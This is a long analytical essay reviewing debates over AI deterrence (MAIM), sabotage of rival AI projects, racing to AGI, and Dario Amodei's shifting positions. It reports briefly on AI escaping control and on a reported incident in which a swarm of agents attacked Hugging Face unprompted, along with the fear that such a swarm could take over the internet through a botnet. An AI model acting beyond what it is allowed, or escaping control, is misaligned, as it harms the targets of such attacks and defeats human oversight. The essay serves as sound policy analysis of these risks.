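Deterrence works on governments that fear retaliation, but it may not work on terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore adds nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI away from such groups. It calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with a licence for each sale, a record of each resale and more inspectors to catch smugglers. It justifies the focus on chips with a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. Developers would also protect model weights from theft by rogue actors and build in safeguards against misuse. The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, covers ways a country can gain strength from AI without seeking a monopoly. The paper calls for American factories to make drones and AI chips,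 with particular concern for chips because an invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply. It also calls for laws governing AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds the use of AI by the armed forces, and policies to limit the political instability that automation might cause.

### Competition without monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not ask the United States to stop competing with China. Hendrycks told Frazier that he expected AI companies to keep moving as fast as they could rather than halt voluntarily. He wanted states to direct their rivalry into robotics, chip manufacturing, drones and other fields in which one side's success would not suddenly threaten the other's survival. In a statement on the paper, Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed American leadership among the reasons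 to adopt its plan. The commission could have accepted most of this programme. In its report, it had called for tighter export controls and expressed concern about dependence on Taiwan's factories. The two sides disagree over the race to be first with an AI that no one else could resist.

Schmidt and Wang had long urged the United States to stay ahead in AI. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 final report warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Hendrycks, by contrast, had co-written *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treats an AI race between states or companies as one of the main sources of catastrophic risk.

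The paper seems to limit Schmidt and Wang's earlier position more than reverse it. Neither the 2021 report nor the advertisement had called for a monopoly on superintelligence, but "winning" had been an open-ended goal, and Schmidt and Wang now named a kind of victory that the United States should not attempt. Hendrycks was still concerned about races but accepted that the rivalry would continue, and proposed using threats to contain its most dangerous part.

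Some readers doubted that this amounted to restraint. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom* quotes a conversation between Hendrycks and the journalist Robert Wright. Hendrycks said he was not advocating an attempt to topple China. He said the main way to do that would be to build a superintelligence, which was extraordinarily risky. When he added that he was not pushing to crush one of the superpowers, Wright replied that he thought Hendrycks's policies were doing just that, but that he might be wrong.

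## April to September 2025: objections to deterrence by sabotage, and the reply

Most critics of MAIM accepted that an American bid for superintelligence might frighten China, but doubted that China could stop the project by threatening to sabotage it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out this doubt in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* on 13 March, eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In April David Abecassis tested the idea against deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The same month, Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In August Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), examined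 how well rival states could watch each other's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to all these critics on 22 September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's essay and the reply.

Deterrence means discouraging an action by attaching a cost to it. The United States, for example, tries to deter China from invading Taiwan by hinting that it would fight and impose sanctions. Abecassis listed seven conditions for success. Most of the objections to MAIM fall under four broader ones:

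1. There is a clear red line, which a state must cross to do what its rival fears.
2. The rival can see the breach in time to act.
3. The rival's threatened response is believable and would work.
4. A state that holds back can expect to be better off for it.

### A clear red line

Wildeford and Delaney found no event in AI development as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack. A state might move toward superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. If AI systems did 60 percent of a company's research one spring, 75 percent by the autumn and 90 percent a year later, a rival would find it hard to say when the company had gone too far.

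Hendrycks and Khoja answered that their strategy does draw a red line at intelligence recursion, as distinct from people doing research with help from AI. They argued that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation of AI without people. They conceded that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone.

Abecassis had already objected that this line is the last point at which a state could react. There may be little distance between AI that writes software on its own, which states would tolerate, and AI that designs a weapon to disable a nuclear arsenal. Companies could also approach the line unintentionally, because a model that programs better for customers will probably be better at AI research too. Its developers cannot predict how much better, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it tools. Rendall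 and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think AI coding agents have become so important to AI engineering that the early stages of recursion have arguably begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws restrain people even when worded vaguely, with terms such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify their limits in talks, and if talks failed, one could use mild sabotage to signal that the other had gone too far. Delaney, who reviewed the debate after the reply, made a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft but would probably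 be more aggressive if it knew that none would.

These examples count against the claim that a deterrent needs a precise threshold. They fit recursion less well, because in each of them everyone can see the event itself, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, and only the response is uncertain. A government watching a foreign AI company might not know whether the event it feared had happened.

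Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. States would then give up some benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might become necessary if recursion proved too close to superintelligence, and say that inspections would help states commit to them. But they hope to leave most AI development alone, while Abecassis wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all.

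### Seeing the breach in time

Arnold worried that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and attack needlessly. He also worried that they might miss a powerful new model design and let China win.

Arnold thought such errors were likely because governments would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are fairly visible, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much and are harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, although American intelligence had followed Chinese AI for years. Dozens of teams and sites would be even harder to monitor, and Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models. A state would also have good reason to spread false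 reports that its project was going badly, since that might save it from sabotage.

Spying could make the rivalry worse. An agent who learns how advanced a laboratory's work is may also learn how to copy it, so the victim cannot tell whether its rival is monitoring the race or trying to win it. Arnold thought spying was easier for China, because American companies had lax security and Chinese laboratories operated under a state with few limits on counterintelligence. However, leading Chinese firms were publishing more of their models.

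Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but said that it does so in any race to superintelligence. They argued that without MAIM, frightened governments would still strike early or by mistake. This is a good reply if governments would be ready to strike anyway. If they would otherwise do nothing, teaching them to treat foreign AI projects as a reason for sabotage adds a new danger. Rehman and colleagues feared this danger. In a passage that Mazarr later quoted, they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity.

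Even an intelligence agency that judges nine out of ten AI projects correctly could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and the agency raises the alarm over 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Among 20 projects, it would raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

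Time matters as much as accuracy. Arnold cited Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja put the time from recursion to superintelligence at "months to years", which they said would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast the rivals act. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. In the starting case, a project needs three months from its first visible sign to an unassailable lead, while the rival needs four months to detect the sign, confirm it and decide what to do.

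| Case | Months from first sign to lead | Months the rival needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 4 | The threat fails by a month |
| The sign appears two months earlier | 5 | 4 | One month left to act |
| The lead takes a year to build | 12 | 4 | Eight months left to act |
| The project can block sabotage after two months | 2 | 4 | The threat fails by two months |
| The rival acts without confirming the sign | 3 | 2 | One month left, but more false alarms |

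Leaders who expect to finish their project before a rival can respond have no reason to fear the rival's threat, however strong its weapons. In the table, the threat fails at three months and works comfortably at a year, the figure Hendrycks had used on the Lawfare podcast, so "months to years" covers both outcomes. Earlier warning, which inspections might provide, helps as much as a slower project does.

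The fourth row reflects an objection Mazarr raised in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay for RAND. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use the system to prevent an attack, and so block the other side's strategy. The time available for sabotage may therefore run out before the project gives its owner a military advantage. The last row shows why Arnold feared a spiral. A government can save time by acting on weaker evidence, and if each side expects the other to do so, each has a reason to strike first.

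Sabotage takes time to prepare, which would lengthen the rival's delay in responding. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers spy on rivals and prepare disruptions as part of their normal work. A government that had prepared its sabotage beforehand would spend most of the delay confirming the threat and deciding whether to act.

Abecassis also objected that using threats of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. It might instead have to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, which the other side would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and develop into a system of verification. That would work as long as laboratories remain easy to penetrate, and would work better for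 China than for the United States if Arnold is right about the difference in the two countries' security.

### A believable and effective response

For nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize must be to justify a first strike:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the loss from the attempt itself. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize must exceed 910. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes attacking unattractive and waiting safe.

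The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI. If the leader succeeds and keeps control of its system, the country behind is left with almost nothing and cannot strike back. If the leader loses control, both are ruined. Hendrycks and Khoja make much the same point in defence of MAIM, objecting that critics judged it by the standards of retaliation when its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. A project's owner might fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible, so Wildeford and Delaney's worry about identifying the attacker matters less than it does for nuclear weapons. But the sabotage has to work, because a rival could not punish the winner afterwards.

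Abecassis drew on the distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. Sabotaging an AI project is deterrence by denial, which tends to be less dangerous than punishment but deters poorly if the project will probably survive.

Abecassis thought an AGI project would survive sabotage. Engineers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may be of different types and belong to different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread. In two tabletop exercises he described, *Superintelligence Rising* and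 *AI 2027*, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He acknowledged that this was a small sample. Players' choices are also weak evidence about what real cyberattacks can do.

Mazarr recalled an objection from his earlier paper with Rehman and Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That limit matters most if AI work can move easily from one site to another. Delaney replied that computing power is currently concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. He added that China might not need to destroy anything, because it could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the armed forces might then be unwilling to trust the model with important work.

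Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that AI projects are vulnerable now, since large data centres are hard to bury and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They then lowered the standard for sabotage, writing that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival goes on to build superintelligence. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and threats aimed specifically at recursion might push it towards less risky methods. This concedes much of Abecassis's case, since he expected sabotage to cause delay. It also means the policy now offers to slow a bid for dominance rather than prevent one.

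A delay would be worth less as AI became cheaper to build. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Rendall's co-authors Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues against sabotage because better algorithms and dispersed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary. One reader of Delaney's review estimated that if efficiency improves about threefold each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide it far more easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if better security made projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

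Wildeford and Delaney thought the biggest problem was that states might not carry out the sabotage, because the threat of retaliation might deter them. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Delaney noted that the United States seemingly could not tell whether China's DF-41 and DF-5B long-range missiles carried conventional or nuclear warheads, so it might mistake a limited strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

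Hendrycks and Khoja did not answer this objection directly, but relied on the ladder of escalation, which leaves the other side time to back down. That makes threats to take the early steps more credible, but threats to take the dangerous ones remain as doubtful as before. A reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article admitted that a state could undermine MAIM by threatening all-out retaliation, and called this plausible though destabilising.

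Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the state seeking total dominance was the coercive one, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney had observed that governments regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms change with strategic reality, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

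It is fair to say that norms can change, but that gives no reason to expect the change before superintelligence arrives. Delaney thought influential people in China were more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models could lead to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney had also questioned whether China would face domination at all, since they thought it was only about six months behind, could steal American models and could protect its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that Chinese analysts were probably as alert to this as American ones.

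Delaney assigned probabilities to the three steps in his version of the argument: about 70 percent that China would expect to be left almost powerless, 60 percent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60 percent that the United States would then back down. The probability of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and raising or lowering each by ten points would change the total to 39 or 15 percent. A reader who was surer of mild sabotage, chiefly cyberattacks, arrived at about 60 percent. Another reader thought 70 percent was too high for the first step, because ageing party leaders would find the threat outlandish and Chinese technology companies would keep assuring them that they were close behind.

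*The Closing Window* (2026) considers the same problem of will under an international agreement to restrain AI. Leaders might refuse to commit to military enforcement, and others might then cheat. But governments worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. A threat of sabotage is therefore more believable when it backs such an agreement than when it comes from a government that is itself racing.

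### A reward for restraint

A threat also works only if the other side has something to lose by defying it. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote on this point, argued that stopping an AI programme is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, because the state loses the programme either way. So a government might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

The earlier example of a president deciding whether to race can test this. Again for illustration, let *V* be the value of winning alone, *r* the value of mutual restraint, and 0 the value of a wrecked project. Restraint is better than racing once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 1 − *r*/*V*.

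| Value of winning alone, *V* | Value of restraint, *r* | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Above 20% |
| 5 | 1 | Above 80% |
| 5 | 0 | None is enough: certainty brings only a tie |
| 100 | 4 | Above 96% |

The objection is strongest in the third row, where a state that gives up its programme gets nothing in return. The answer is to raise *r*, for example by sharing the benefits of AI or by convincing each side that the other has stopped too. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests eventually sharing the benefits. Wider hostilities would also help to deter, because they would make a wrecked project worse than no project, but MAIM would then return to deterrence by punishment, which is riskier.

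A critic writing the day after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared compared superintelligence to a jackpot of potentially infinite value. Under nuclear deterrence, mutual restraint is a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium. The critic argued that MAIM has no such equilibrium, because a government that expects an infinite prize will always prefer racing to holding back, and will also prefer attacking its rival to cooperating with it.

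That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the prize is infinite. With an infinite prize, a government should race even if the chance of sabotage were 99.9 percent, or the chance of killing its own population nearly as high, and no government behaves like this. With a large but finite prize, as in the table, deterrence remains possible but needs near-certain sabotage, which MAIM's critics think it cannot offer. Abecassis reached a similar result without assuming infinite gains. He added that risk-averse leaders might hold back from a gamble that looked favourable on paper, but that fear of a rival's victory could also make them bolder than usual. He thought neither Washington nor Beijing would be content with a balance that might leave it inferior.

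Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state that persisted despite warnings and mild sabotage would reveal its hostile intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. They did not believe that a state expecting this response would keep racing regardless. Their argument supports the claim that racing could harm the state that attempts it. They said little about what a state gains by stopping, though they suggested that deterrence could lead to agreements that benefit both sides.

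Deterrence also requires a state that holds back to believe that its rival will not attack anyway, as it might after misreading the purpose of an ordinary data centre. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could reassure a rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. It adapts models that political scientists use to study how states show they are willing to fight. In the adapted models, only the leading state knows its own intentions. The rival sees the leader's signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the leader gains its advantage. A convincing signal could remove the rival's reason to attack without ending the leader's project, whereas MAIM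 requires the project to stop.

The country leading in AI would find it hard to signal peaceful intent convincingly, because it will face few constraints once it has the advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would accept American assurances about peaceful use. Delaney suggested that the United States could add a rule to its AI systems' specifications that they must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a replacement without the rule. He thought American leaders might be reluctant to accept such a limit, and foreign governments would need a way to check that the rule existed and worked.

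### Evidence and proposals since the reply

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they described as pre-emption. The comparison supports the idea that a state will use force to keep a rival from acquiring a decisive weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case does not show that either China or the United States would attack the other.

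An attack on a data centre would be better evidence for MAIM if the attacker meant to stop a bid for superintelligence and the victim then held back. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives another reason to expect attacks on data centres. As armed forces come to depend on AI, the data centres that train and run their systems may become military targets, like airfields and missile silos. A hostile state might also use propaganda to inflame local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects that supply them. Such attacks would show that AI infrastructure is vulnerable, as MAIM assumes, but not that fear of sabotage restrains research, because a country at war would have reason to strike military computing whatever it thought about superintelligence.

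Mazarr saw little sign that governments already thought in MAIM's terms. American officials believed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. He expected superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so there would be no single moment when a country could gain complete dominance or its rivals would have good reason for a preventive attack. If he is right, MAIM guards against an unlikely danger. His argument fails if AI rapidly improves itself, and his proposal would then have to rely on its other protections.

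Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises of restraint with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and measures to hide, disperse, defend and duplicate AI infrastructure so that no attack could cripple it. Those protections are nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave the largest projects unfortified. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's inability to launch a successful first strike.

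Mueller, another of the original RAND critics, took a similar line in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out attacks. Frelinger and Mueller think this would both deter conflict and protect technological progress. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and considers the lack of one a significant gap. Under that strategy, the government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, in a detailed and largely classified policy, and publish a shorter, vaguer warning to adversaries. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a heavily hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. A rival that believed superintelligence was near could well see American hardening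 as that dangerous, while one that shared Mazarr's view would have little reason to object.

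## Mid-2025: whether a lead, or a single state project, would bring the promised gains

Most of the argument over sabotage assumed that a finished AGI project would give its owner an advantage worth preventing. In July 2025 Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that advocates of a race underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. Their paper addresses one of the two gains that people expected from an AGI Manhattan Project, a lead over China. The other was greater safety from centralising development in one government project instead of several competing companies.

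Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing if it chooses its AI policy mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Advocates of racing hold much the same beliefs about AGI and China as Aschenbrenner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first assume these beliefs are true and examine the downsides of racing, then ask whether AGI would be decisive and whether anyone else is racing.

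### What hurrying costs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They list five ways in which AI might cause one. Katzke and Futerman had already described three of these: war, tyranny and a system that escapes control. The other two could continue after one country had won:

- A series of smaller shocks weakens institutions until they collapse.
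- People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, because those who do so outcompete those who don't, until nobody can take the decisions back.

Alignment, which means making AI act as its developers intend, deals directly only with the danger that a system escapes control. Even if a government's AI obeyed it perfectly, its ministries might within ten years depend on systems that no official understands. Anyone who races for AI expecting to solve alignment and then enjoy the benefits has overlooked the other four dangers.

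Racing would also leave less time for non-technical measures. Parliaments need months or years to pass laws, and governments need time to negotiate and calm crises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry especially about nuclear crises, in which autonomous weapons might attack command systems and AI advice might leave leaders only minutes to decide. They cite an experiment in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. They concede that better AI systems could also make military decisions more reliable.

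Advocates of racing make a good argument that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones and may be able to use them to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable system a developer can handle safely with the most capable system it has built. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. Developers can use tests to detect when the second is about to overtake the first, but they must then be able to stop. A test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon protects nobody if the company has to release the model anyway. Racing removes the ability to stop, and with it much of the value of the tests.

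If a race doubled the rate of progress, researchers would also have half as much time to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it. This assumes the same number of people work on safety either way, but a race would more likely pull people and computing power away from safety work.

### Why coming first might not be decisive

Katzke and Futerman grant that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because the dangers they describe grow with that advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum drop that assumption halfway through their paper. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that the leader might dominate a rival 15 levels behind but not one that is a single level behind. A decisive advantage would then depend on the size of the lead rather than on who reached AGI first.

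The two authors doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. Each further improvement may need more computing power and data than the last, which makes leading harder than following. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, and spies can steal the model itself. On a five-level security scale, where the fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state, they put AI companies at level two or three. They think no quick fix could raise a company to level four or five within a few months. A rival who feared defeat could also resort to sabotage or missiles.

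Theft limits how far a country can pull ahead. If, for example, the leading country advances one level a month and its rival steals its best model every six months, the lead never exceeds about six levels, well short of 15. If the leader's AI began to improve itself and the pace rose to five levels a month, the lead would reach 30 levels before the next theft. The argument from theft is therefore strong if progress is steady but weak if AI rapidly improves itself.

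Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate the objection about recursive self-improvement, answering that very rapid improvement would make loss of control more likely and that no government would hold the advantage if the system escaped. This is a good reason to fear recursive self-improvement, but it does not show that a country that kept control would fail to dominate. They admit that none of their reasons is conclusive.

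They also doubt that better AI would quickly become military power. They cite the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity to support the view that strength in war depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Those weapons have to be built, and robotics has progressed slowly, so a country with the best AI but too few drone factories might have excellent designs and still have only a small air force.

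Together, *The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* imply that the race invites war if superintelligence is decisive, and that the prize is much smaller than advocates supposed if it is not. But the two objections cannot both apply in full. A less decisive advantage would give China less reason to attack and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, make losing the race less terrible. An advocate could still argue that a lead would help the United States win a war over Taiwan without enabling it to disarm China's nuclear forces. Neither paper offers much argument against a race for that kind of advantage.

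### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their argument by revising one set of payoffs three times. The payoffs below are for one state, and its rival faces the same ones. They say only the order of the numbers matters. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for the state to do better by holding back too.

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Hold back if rival's restraint is likelier than |
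|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | never |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | never |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | never: at best a tie |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

After the third row, the paper states that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The paper justifies the increase with the gains from cooperation, such as joint work on safety techniques, shared protection against misuse, and common rules for testing.

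The paper understates its own case here. It describes five catastrophes that could strike a lone racer, yet it keeps the value of racing alone at 4 and subtracts the risks only when both sides race. If it also cut the value of racing alone to 2, restraint would be the better choice in the third row whenever the rival was more likely than not to hold back. The gains from cooperation would then strengthen the conclusion, but it would not depend on them.

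### Amodei's defence of a lead

Dario Amodei argued for an American lead but did not ask for a state project. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and thought what happened next would depend on whether China had them too.

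If China got millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both countries had such systems. He did not think the balance would last, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and had a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, he expected a "unipolar" world, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he said, the United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He said he wanted to keep military dominance from authoritarian states, not to deny their people the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

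Export controls on chips partly answer the argument about theft and imitation. Amodei disputed the widespread conclusion that DeepSeek's success showed these controls were useless. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at roughly the cost this trend predicted. Companies spend such savings on training better models, so the leaders would continue to need more chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek had some 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that a country can hide trade on that scale, but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion of it. Someone who steals a model's weights also needs chips to run it, and with few chips can run far fewer copies than the owner.

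Anthropic kept to this position for the next year and a half. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that DeepSeek would stay near the frontier only if it could get far more chips. In December Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor in China's progress that Washington could control. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and insisted that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, had to lead.

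This case rests mostly on the claim that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one. Jack Clark (2025), another founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. He also said winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because the technology itself carried risks.

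Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address national self-interest first because it is easier to argue for than a moral duty to win. They think the same arguments defeat the moral version. They are right about loss of control, because an AI that nobody can stop is as bad for the world whichever country built it. If the developers keep control, though, it matters a great deal who they are. The moral case for racing therefore depends on how much a race lowers the chance of a Chinese victory and how much it raises the chance of losing control. Suppose a Chinese victory is half as bad as a loss of control. Racing is then worth it only if it lowers the first chance by more than twice as much as it raises the second. If racing cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 30 to 10 percent, for example, it would have to raise the chance of losing control by less than 10 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum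 do not estimate either change.

Advocates also say that if one country holds back, the only result is a different winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, but they deny that anyone can be certain. In 2025 governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers published many of their best models. They would expect none of this in a real race. Like Tegmark, they expect that if one country races, the other becomes more likely to do so. A country that holds back can also use sanctions, inspections or threats. These points weaken the claim that a race is inevitable, but they do less to reassure a government that thinks its rival will probably race. Even under their final payoffs, that government should hold back only if it sees more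 than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

The remaining argument, made earlier by Aschenbrenner, is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. This works only if the leader eventually uses that time, and the habits that help win a race make it hard to stop racing.

### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving up some of the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

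Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were too weak then, he said, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

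Amodei accepted much of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued about speed and safety research, though he thought it became true only once capable models arrived. He did not accept their conclusion about China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Shultz quotes him as writing that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that he also wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, which he thought could widen the American lead over three to five years.

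In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. In the same essay he proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

He has not withdrawn the argument that democracies must stay ahead, but he has changed his mind about how fast they should go. This removes one argument from his earlier case. In January 2025 he had hoped that a temporary lead might become permanent because AI would help to build better AI, and his proposed speed limits would restrain that process. The United States would be left with a lead of some months, which it can use for safety work and has to keep defending.

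Those months may not be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would make one year's progress and reach any dangerous level of capability a year later than otherwise. The table is illustrative and starts from a lead of 6.5 months.

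| Speed of Chinese developers | Chinese progress in two years | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months' worth | China leads by 5.5 months |
| Three-quarters | 18 months' worth | The United States leads by 0.5 months |
| Half | 12 months' worth | The United States leads by 6.5 months |

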